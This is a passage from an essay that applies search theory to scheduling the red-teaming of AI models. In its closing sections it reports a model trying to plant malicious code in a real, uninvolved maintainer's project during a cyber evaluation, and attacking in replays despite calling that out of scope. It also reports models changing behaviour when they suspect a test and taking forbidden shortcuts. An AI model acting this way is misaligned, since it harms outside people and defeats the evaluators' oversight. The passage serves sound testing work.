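*Binomial Searching for a Random Number of Multinomially Hidden Objects* (Kimeldorf and Smith, 1979) studies the search for every defect in a system with several components. It shows that when the number of defects is positive-Poisson, always choosing the look with the highest index minimises the expected cost of finding them all. A look that costs *c* and would find *a* defects on average has index (e^*a* − 1)/*c*. An exchange argument gives similar formulas for the other two goals. The table compares a one-hour look that would find 1 hazard on average with a two-hour look that would find 1.8.

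| Goal | Index | One-hour look | Two-hour look |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | (1 − e^(−a))/c | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| As many as possible, early | a/c | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All | (e^a − 1)/c | 1.72 | 2.52 |

A team that wants to find all the hazards starts with the longer look, because it can't finish until it has cleared the places that hold many hazards. The choice of goal hardly matters for rare hazards. For example, a one-hour look with a = 0.1 scores 0.095, 0.100 and 0.105 on the three indices.

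If the team has no prior, it can plan for the worst case, in which an adversary hides a known number of targets in different boxes. Lidbetter solved this game in 2013 for looks that never miss. The adversary's best strategy is to choose each set of boxes with probability proportional to the product of their search times. For two targets in boxes that take 1, 2 and 3 hours to search, every search order then takes an average of 5.45 hours to find both, and changing the order after finding the first doesn't help.

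When a box can hold more than one target, the searcher also has to decide whether to look again where the last one turned up. *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2017) solves the case of two objects and two boxes that take equal effort to search. After finding the first object, the searcher should open the same box again with probability two-thirds. Choosing with equal probability between the boxes that may still hold something is slightly worse, taking up to 2.75 looks on average instead of 2.67.

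In all these results, the search can end when the last target is found. A red team can't tell when it has found the last hazard, because it doesn't know how many the model has.

### Failures that nobody has listed

A team can still estimate how likely it is to find something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. Suppose 200 similar probes, drawn independently, found 12 kinds of failure, 5 of them only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next such probe finds a new kind is the number of kinds found once divided by the number of probes, which here is 5/200, or 2.5%.

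Single sightings matter because the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of probes, estimates the chance that the next probe finds a new kind. A kind that occurs in a share q of probes goes unseen through 200 probes with probability (1 − q)^200, so it adds q(1 − q)^200 to that chance. It is seen exactly once with probability 200q(1 − q)^199, which divided by 200 is q(1 − q)^199, almost the same as the amount it adds. Summing over all kinds, seen and unseen, gives the estimate.

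Testers can easily spoil the estimate. If they rerun each new failure to confirm it and count the rerun as another probe, no kind of failure is seen just once and the estimate drops to zero. They also have to decide what counts as a new kind.

The estimate is also rough. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012) prove an error bound in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* that holds for any distribution of failures. With 200 probes and 95% confidence, the margin is about 36 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only that the true chance is below 38%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 255,000 probes.

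Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give a tighter bound on the chance of a new kind of failure in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Testers can check this bound after every test and stop whenever it is low enough, whereas an ordinary confidence bound loses its guarantee under repeated checking. The method treats testing as a series of bets that new failures have become rarer than some threshold, and large winnings count as evidence that they have. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure. The chance of a new kind began at around 15%, and certifying that it had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Certifying a lower chance would take more sessions, and the method does not distinguish trivial failures from catastrophic ones.

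Software testers have used the same statistics for *fuzzing*, feeding a program automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares a fuzzer to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest, where the number of species seen only once or twice is the best guide to how many remain unseen. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for 8.2 months in total. The estimates became more accurate as the runs went on, even though the fuzzer adapts its inputs to what it has already found. That result may be too encouraging, because *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites other work in which existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk from undiscovered bugs.

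### Choosing among sources of discoveries

Bubeck and his co-authors wanted to find as many faults as possible that could bring down a power grid, with only minutes to run simulations. They had several sources of candidate faults and had to decide which to use next. Their rule, Good-UCB, adds a bonus to each source's Good–Turing estimate and picks the source with the highest total. The bonus, which shrinks as a source is used more, keeps a few unlucky draws from ruling that source out. For a red team, a source could be an attack family or an automated attack generator.

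In one of their simulations, the share of interesting items halves from each of seven sources to the next, from 51.2% down to 0.8%. By their formulas for very large sources, using all seven equally takes twice as many draws as Good-UCB to bring the undiscovered share down to 0.8% in every source. They ignore the time and money each draw takes, so a team with slow and fast sources would have to adapt the rule.

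When sources overlap, always picking the one most likely to yield something new can be a mistake, even for a team that knows the true chances. Suppose one source always reveals hazard 1. A second reveals either hazard 1 or hazard 2, with probability 40% each, and a third does the same for hazards 1 and 3. With two draws, the greedy strategy uses the first source and then either of the others, finding 1.4 hazards on average. Bubeck and colleagues point out that using the second and third sources gives 1.44. Starting with the second source, then using the third if hazard 1 has turned up and the first if it hasn't, gives 1.56.

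### Paying people for novelty

Human testers choose their own attacks, so a manager has to steer them indirectly, such as through pay. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, a draft paper by Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), reports two preregistered experiments from April and July 2025, with 521 and 554 recruits from an online panel. Each person had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, and tried to make it produce harassing messages. Software scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment, and for novelty by how much its meaning differed from that of earlier messages.

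The control group's bonus was proportional to the harassment score. The treatment group's bonus was also multiplied by novelty, on a scale from 0 to 1 in the first experiment, in April, and from 1 to 2 in the second, in July. For the same harassment score, treated testers therefore earned no more than the control group in April and no less in July.

In both experiments, the treatment group was paid for harassment multiplied by novelty but scored lower on that measure than the control group. Its best replies were only marginally more novel, and it was clearly worse at eliciting harassment. The evidence for the overall drop is modest, because the p-values of 0.025 and 0.037 come from one-sided tests in the opposite direction to the preregistered hypothesis. Two-sided tests would roughly double them. Novelty pay produced more per euro in April but not in July, and the April gain was partly because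 the formula paid less.

In both experiments, when the researchers counted only replies above a minimum harassment score, the treatment group's replies were more novel at every threshold they tried. A manager could therefore pay for novelty only when a reply is clearly harmful. Rehse and colleagues also note that testers can't learn from a single novelty score which areas remain unexplored. A list of neglected areas might help more, though they didn't test one. Professional red-teamers may also respond differently from panel members.

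### When the search finds nothing

In the original six-probe example, with at most one hazard, suppose the team has run the A probes, B1 and C in seven hours and found nothing. Either there is a hazard that B2 would find, which had an 8% chance at the start, or there is no hazard, which had a 30% chance. The chance that a hazard remains is therefore 0.08/0.38, or about 21%, down from 70% before testing. B2's chance of finding a hazard has risen from 8% to the same 21%.

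*Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds a penalty for giving up without finding anything. Here B2 takes four hours and has a 21% chance of avoiding the penalty, so it is worth running if the penalty is equivalent to more than 19 hours of work.

The figure of 21% depends heavily on the assumptions:

- If each place may independently hold a hazard, the chance for B2 is still 8%, because the other results have no bearing on it.
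- If every probe misses a hazard 20% of the time, the chance that one remains is about 40%.
- If 10 of the 30 points for "no hazard" really belong to a hazard that no probe on the list can find, the chance is 47%. Running B2 as well and finding nothing would still leave it at 33%.

The stopping paper has a place for the last case, an "unsearchable" location with its own prior, but somebody has to choose that prior.

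Testers can instead report an upper limit on the failure rate, which needs no prior. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 independent prompts without a harmful output put the rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The limit applies only to prompts drawn the same way as those tested. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, they count as one trial because they are not independent.

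One trial can still be strong evidence if it separates acceptable models from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, a tester who started at even odds should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers that chance only to 40%. Kaur therefore recommends trying the procedure on a model known to have the hazard and reporting how often it succeeds there.

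### Behind a gate that never opened

If the break-in fails in the two-stage attack described earlier, the success gate prevents the second stage from running. Assuming the two stages are independent, a hazard behind the entrance is as likely as before, so the team should record the second stage as untested rather than passed.

A strong gate lowers the risk from a hazard behind it, since the hazard does no harm if attackers can't get through. But attackers may have more time or skill than the testers. If each attempt works 1% of the time, a team that makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of never getting in, while attackers who make 500 attempts between them have a 99% chance of getting in at least once, so ten failures are weak evidence that the gate will hold. I would report the gate's pass rate separately and, where possible, start some tests from a prepared state behind it.

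### Keeping some tests random

A schedule built for fast discovery distorts the measured failure rate. Suppose 90% of a customer-service model's conversations are about refunds, where it fails 0.1% of the time, and 10% are about account access, where it fails 10% of the time. Users encounter a failure in about 1.1% of conversations. A team that directs 90% of its probes at account access to find failures quickly, and the rest at refunds, sees failures in about 9% of all its probes.

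The team can correct for this by weighting each result by how often users raise its topic divided by how often the team tested it. A refund failure would get a weight of nine, and an account-access failure a weight of one-ninth. This works only if the team knows both frequencies, and an expert following a hunch can't say how likely any prompt was. Weighting also can't correct for topics the team never tests.

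Li and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed share of tests for random draws from expected use, which also limits the weights. If a fifth of the tests are random, no result can have a weight above five. When returns fall and there are no gates, giving up a fifth of the search effort lowers the chance of discovery by at most a fifth of its value, and the random tests may also find something.

The right share of random tests depends on what the team wants to claim. By Kaur's figures, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 random tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. A team with 1,500 tests could reserve a fifth of them and support the 1% claim. With only 500 tests, a fifth would support a claim that the rate is below about 3%. A fifth seems a reasonable starting point to me, but the team should work out how many random tests its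 claim requires before setting the share.

Developers can draw the random tests from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) keeps the opening of real, de-identified conversations, has the new model write the next reply, and checks the replies for misbehaviour. This gives a forecast that the developer can compare with what happens after release. The method covers ordinary use much better than deliberate attacks, for which Kaur knows of no large public collection of real examples.

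## Hazards that move, hide or respond to testing

Koopman's first premise was that the target doesn't move. There is a good case for keeping this premise in red-teaming, because a language model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its responses) don't change during testing. If testers start a new conversation for each probe and keep the same settings, every probe tests the same model. A weakness therefore can't move into a region the team has already covered, unlike a submarine, which can move into water an aircraft has just searched.

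This argument applies only to one version of a model, under fixed conditions, during the test. It doesn't cover the product around the model, because a company can change a filter or the model's standing instructions overnight without changing the weights.

Fixed weights also guarantee only that the same input gives the same range of responses. In a long task, the input includes everything the model has done so far, so its behaviour can drift within a single run. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AISI's cyber tests in which the longer Anthropic's Mythos 5 had worked on its task, the more often it wrongly answered that the person it was attacking was simulated. Inputs can also differ between a test and real use, and a model with fixed weights can respond to that difference every time.

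### Updates that move a hazard

Suppose each update removes an existing hazard from a region 40% of the time and puts a new one into a clean region 5% of the time. If a region holds a hazard with probability x before an update, it holds one with probability 0.6x + 0.05(1 − x) afterwards. Old test results then become less informative with each update, as follows.

| Updates since the test | Chance of a hazard if the test found one | Chance of a hazard if the region was clean |
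|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 38% | 8% |
| 3 | 26% | 9% |
| Many | 11% | 11% |

The gap between the two columns shrinks by 45% with each update. Both clean results and discoveries go out of date, which a team can easily forget when it reuses last year's report. If the developer also patches what the team found, the values in the middle column fall faster.

Updates also change detection functions. According to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. Suppose the average time rose from 10 minutes to 400 and the exponential detection function applies. An hour's search would then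 have a 99.8% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in the old model and a 14% chance in the new one. A team still using the old detection function would mistake an unsuccessful hour for near-proof that the new model was safe.

The theory of moving targets assumes that the searcher knows how likely each path is but not which one the target takes. Suppose a hazard is in region A with probability 0.6 or in region B with probability 0.4. The team has one hour of testing before an update and one hour after it, and each hour in the right region finds the hazard 63% of the time, as in Koopman's example. A hazard in A would stay there after the update, but a hazard in B would move to one of four new regions with equal probability.

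| Plan | First hour in A | First hour in B | Found by the update | Found by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 42 minutes | 18 minutes | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Best for both hours | 12 minutes | 48 minutes | 33.0% | 64.0% |

Both plans search A for the whole second hour. The better plan is more than seven points behind before the update because it prioritizes B, which will soon be much harder to search, over A, which can be searched later. No plan is best at both moments, so this problem, unlike the fixed-target problem, has no uniformly optimal plan, even though returns diminish and there are no gates.

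Brown (1980), in *Optimal Search for a Moving Target in Discrete Time and Space*, showed how to find the best plan when the detection function is exponential. For each period, the searcher calculates the probability that the target is in each place and is missed by the effort in all other periods, past and future. The searcher then uses these probabilities in place of the prior and divides that period's effort according to Koopman's equal-rate condition. A plan is optimal if every period's effort meets this condition.

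The team can compute the best plan by starting from the myopic plan and revising one period at a time. In the example, the second hour in A would miss a hazard there 37% of the time, so A's figure for the first hour is 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22, compared with 0.4 for B. Equalising the rates gives 12 minutes in A and 48 in B. The second hour should still be spent entirely in A, so the calculation stops. In general the team would keep cycling through the periods. No revision lowers the chance of detection, and the revisions converge on the best plan because the chance of missing the target is a convex function of the effort. *Optimal Search for Moving Targets* (Stone, Royset and Washburn, 2016) covers the wider theory, including searchers who can reach only certain places from their current position.

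A red team would have trouble supplying the paths, because it would need to know where hazards go when a developer retrains a model. Retests of old findings show only whether a hazard has left its old region. The aim may also differ from that of a submarine search, where a detection counts whenever it happens. If next week's update will remove a hazard completely, finding it today gives only a week's protection. Searching B early makes sense if the update would only disguise the hazard.

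### Regions that change while the team is elsewhere

The Gittins index relies on each branch staying the same while the testers work on another. Options that change while left alone are called *restless bandits*, and the index can give the wrong order for testing them.

Suppose a developer updates an AI agent every week and the red team has time for one probe after each update. The probe never misses. Each update to the agent's plug-ins has a 30% chance of introducing a hazard, which the next update removes. Each update to its core instructions has a 10% chance of introducing a hazard, which stays until the team finds it and the developer fixes it. Neither part holds more than one hazard at a time.

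Under the myopic rule, the team probes the core every fourth week, as soon as the chance of a hazard there passes 30% (it is then 34.4%), and finds 31.1 hazards per 100 weeks. If the team waits until the tenth week, when the chance is 65.1%, it finds 33.5 per 100 weeks, because waiting a week to probe the core doesn't lose a hazard there, whereas a plug-in hazard will be gone by the next week.

Whittle proposed an index for such problems in 1988. In this example, it's the price per probe at which the team wouldn't care whether it probed a region now or a week later. Let r(k) be the chance of a hazard k weeks after the last probe. Probing every k weeks at price W earns (r(k) − W)/k per week. Setting this equal to the figure for k + 1 weeks gives

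W = r(k) − k × [r(k + 1) − r(k)].

The index is the present chance of discovery minus an allowance for how much waiting would increase it. After four weeks the core's index is 8 points, and it first exceeds 30 after ten weeks. Waiting doesn't increase the chance for the plug-ins, so their index is always 30. Comparing the two indices gives the best schedule here. But Whittle's rule isn't optimal for restless bandits in general, and in some problems the index isn't well defined. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-hard problems in earlier sections and probably harder.

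In this example, the schedule that finds the most hazards is poor for users because it leaves core hazards live for weeks. It leaves an average of 0.38 hazards live after each week's probe. The myopic schedule leaves 0.22, and probing the core every third week leaves 0.20, the lowest possible average. A team that monitors a live product should probably count weeks of exposure instead of discoveries.

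### A hazard placed by an opponent

An opponent who knows how the searcher thinks poses a harder problem than a target that moves at random, regardless of what the searcher does. Game theory can solve this harder problem exactly in small cases.

Suppose a hider puts a hazard in one of two places, A or B, and wants the search to last as long as possible. Testing A takes one hour, testing B takes three, and neither test misses. If the searcher always starts with A, a hider who knows this will always choose B, and the search will take four hours. Always starting with B also takes four hours in the worst case.

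The searcher can do better by starting with the cheap place a quarter of the time, at random.

- If the hazard is in the cheap place, the search takes ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 4 = 3.25 hours on average.
- If it's in the expensive place, the search takes ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 3 = 3.25 hours.

The hider can't push the average above 3.25 hours, but can hold it there by hiding in the place that is quicker to search with probability ¼ and in the slower one with probability ¾. Both places then have a density of 25 percentage points per hour, so the searcher can't use the density rule to choose which to search first.

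*On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling* gives the solution for any number of ungated places. The hider chooses each place with probability proportional to its search time. The searcher picks the first place with the same probabilities, then searches the others in a uniformly random order. With places that take one, two and three hours to search, the average time to find the hazard is 4.17 hours wherever it is hidden.

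The paper also proves that, even with examination gates, the hider in equilibrium never makes any set of places denser than the whole list, when each set's cost includes its prerequisites. If some set were denser, the searcher would do best to complete the densest one first, so the hider would do better to move the hazard out of it.

On a tree, this pushes hazards towards the ends of the branches. Suppose a two-hour survey must be completed before either a one-hour test or a three-hour test, and a separate six-hour test has no prerequisites. The hider never puts the hazard in the survey, because the searcher must complete the survey before reaching either test that follows it. The two branches take six hours each, so the hider gives each half the probability. In the survey branch, the hider divides that half between the two tests in proportion to their durations.

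| Probe | Hours | Must come after | Hider's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2 | – | 0 |
| Short test | 1 | Survey | 1/8 |
| Long test | 3 | Survey | 3/8 |
| Separate test | 6 | – | 1/2 |

The searcher finishes one branch before starting the other, and begins with the separate test with probability 9/16. Of the tests behind the survey, the short one goes first with probability 1/4. This strategy finds the hazard in 8.625 hours on average, whichever test would expose it. Any fixed order takes 12 hours if only the last test would expose the hazard. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Lidbetter (2018) report in *The expanding search ratio of a graph* that Alpern and Lidbetter solved this game for all trees in 2013.

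Randomising the order of tests can at most halve the worst-case expected time to find a hazard. *On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling* shows that the expected time under best play is at least half the total time for the whole list, and even a careless fixed schedule takes no longer than that total. The paper leaves open whether the best strategies can be computed quickly under arbitrary gates.

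Angelopoulos and his co-authors instead measure success by the *search ratio*, which is the time the searcher takes divided by the time someone who knew the hazard's location would need to reach it. This seems closer to what a red team cares about, because it compares the testers with a well-informed attacker. Taking four hours to reach a weakness is tolerable if such an attacker would need three, but bad if the attacker would need only one.

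In the two-place game, always starting with the nearer place now has a worst-case ratio of 4/3. The best random strategy starts there 90% of the time and lowers the ratio only to 1.3. Randomising helps more when several places are about equally far away. With ten equally distant places, a fixed order has a worst-case ratio of 10 and a random order has an expected ratio of 5.5. For trees, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best fixed schedule searches the places in order of their distance from the start. This order is much easier to compute than a Gittins index.

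### Is red-teaming such a game?

Training produces a language model's weaknesses without anyone hiding them and without regard to how long each one takes to test, so past results from similar models can help locate them. The hider's prior ignores this information. Suppose a team has good evidence that the hazard is in the quicker place to test with probability 70%. Starting there takes 1.9 hours on average, and the randomised strategy takes 3.25. Randomising would therefore add 1.35 hours to the average search to shorten the worst case by 45 minutes.

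Attackers are opponents, but they choose among weaknesses that already exist. They also have to search for them, so they have reason to prefer a weakness that takes an hour to find over one that takes three, whereas the hider in the game prefers the one that takes longer. A team worried mainly about outside attackers should therefore give extra weight to shallow hazards that are quick to find, which is closer to the search ratio than to the original game.

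Patching is a better reason to use the game. Suppose two families of attack can each expose ten hazards. A round of testing finds 90% of the hazards in the first family and 30% in the second, and the developer fixes everything the testers find. On average, one hazard is left in the first family and seven in the second. After another round on both, the averages fall to 0.1 and 4.9. The remaining hazards are concentrated where the tests are weakest, much as if someone had hidden them there. A team that kept ranking the families by their original success rates would spend its time on the first family, where almost no hazards remain.

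The case for randomising is strongest when a developer knows an outside evaluator's schedule and has a stake in the result. Suppose the evaluator has ten tests of equal length and time for five. If it runs the same five every year, a developer can prepare for those and neglect the rest. If it draws five at random, it has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that only one test would expose, whichever test that is. The evaluator can still use the density rule to design the list, provided it draws whole packages, so that it never runs a test without the survey that test needs.

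A schedule based on evidence seems better for a company's own team, whose developers want to know about every hazard. The team can account for patching by updating its prior after each round.

### Voiced suspicion and changed behaviour

A model can also respond to the test itself. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the project of a real software maintainer uninvolved in the exercise. AISI (2026) reported in October that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task across 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 1% or less for the three later Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

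The later Anthropic models also mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) much more often in their written reasoning. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The AISI team concludes that it can't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment, because the models may have recognised the test.

Suspicions are hard to count. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing in 45% of cases. The question may have prompted that answer, so the 45% figure doesn't show what influenced the model during the task, but the 2% figure could easily be too low.

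In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Such monitors typically include another AI model that reads the agent's reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Testers use the same reasoning to count how often an agent says it suspects a test, so a low count may become less reassuring.

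Suspicion can also bias the results in either direction. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack more freely than it would in real use, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, while a model that thinks someone is testing its alignment may hold back. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than its rate in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence when a model has said it is in a simulation, because some models also say this in real use.

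A schedule depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), two OpenAI researchers compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. All six models behaved safely less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

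*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect in one model, from a small experiment that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that said the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the shortcut rate from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

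Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 fall between the two kinds of evidence. A reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

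A team can get that estimate from a comparison like peralice's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 34% to 7%, it needs about 31 runs with the added line and 31 without it. Detecting a drop from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400 of each, but an effect that small would hardly alter a schedule. The comparison can still understate the problem, because a model may suspect a test even without the added line.

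Asking the model what it would do cannot replace such runs. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident, adding up to 16 pieces of information that pointed to a real, uninvolved maintainer. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly said that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. Questions take minutes and long tasks take hours, but testers who relied on questions would have missed this hazard almost entirely.

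### What suspicion does to a schedule

Let u be the share of probes in which the model doesn't suspect a test, and d the chance that such a probe exposes a hazard that is present. If the behaviour appears only in those probes, the chance that any given probe exposes it falls from d to ud. The table assumes that d is 20% and that the model's suspicion is independent from one probe to the next.

| Probes without suspicion (u) | Chance per probe | Found within 10 probes | Probes needed for a 90% chance |
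|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 89% | 11 |
| 50% | 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 10% | 2% | 18% | 114 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Unsuccessful searches are also weaker evidence that the hazard is absent. Suppose the prior probability of the hazard is 20% and the team has run 20 probes without finding it. If the model never suspected a test (u = 100%), the probability falls to 0.3%. If u is 10%, the probability falls only to 14%, and if u is zero, it stays at 20%.

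Suspicion changes the order of probes even when it affects every region equally. Suppose region A has a prior of 0.6, region B has a prior of 0.3, every probe takes an hour, and d is 60%. Without suspicion, the team should switch to B after one failure in A. If u is 10%, each failure lowers the probability that the hazard is in A so little that the team should probe A 12 times before trying B.

If some regions arouse more suspicion than others, the team should multiply each region's index by its own u. A region with an index of 12 points per hour and a u of 30% is then worth 3.6 points per hour, so it should come after an ordinary region worth 5.

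This changes if the scenario itself reveals that it is a test. Suppose 10% of scenarios look real to the model on every run and the other 90% never do. Repeating one scenario then has at most a 10% chance of finding the hazard, however many times the team runs it. After a few failures, the team should switch to a different scenario, whereas it should keep repeating the same one if suspicion arises independently on each run. A team can tell which case applies by checking whether voiced suspicions cluster in particular scenarios.

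### Better tests or more tests

A team can use its testing time to run more probes or to make each one harder to tell from real use. A more realistic probe gives a higher chance of detection per hour if it raises u by a larger factor than it raises the time per probe. Suppose a plain probe takes one hour with a u of 10%, a realistic one takes four hours with a u of 60%, and d is 50%. The plain probe then adds 5 percentage points of detection chance per hour, and the realistic one adds 7.5. In 20 hours, 20 plain probes find the hazard 64% of the time, and five realistic ones find it 83% of the time. If the model's suspicion depends only on the scenario, and the team uses the same scenario for every probe, these figures fall to 10% and 58%.

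Most of the extra work is often set-up, such as building a convincing copy of a company's systems. This set-up works like the survey that opens an examination gate. Suppose it takes 12 hours, and each realistic probe then takes one hour. Assuming again that suspicion is independent between probes, the two plans compare as follows.

| Total hours | Plain probes only | Build first, then realistic probes |
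|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 0% |
| 14 | 51% | 51% |
| 15 | 54% | 66% |
| 20 | 64% | 94% |

The team should run the plain probes if it has less than 14 hours and build if it has more. As with the survey, a team following the myopic rule would never build while plain probes were available.

A more realistic test isn't necessarily safer, as AISI's incident shows. A test that touches the real internet is hard to distinguish from real use because it is real use for the people it reaches. AISI has since tightened its sandboxing, security and monitoring, and the follow-up experiments ran entirely in simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it so often recognised the simulation.

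If u is zero, the density rule and the Gittins index both give the region a value of zero, so the team spends its hours elsewhere. That is the right choice, but the record should list the region as untested, like a stage behind a gate that never opened. To learn anything about the region, the team needs other evidence, such as readings of the model's internal activity or the comparison with real use that Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track.
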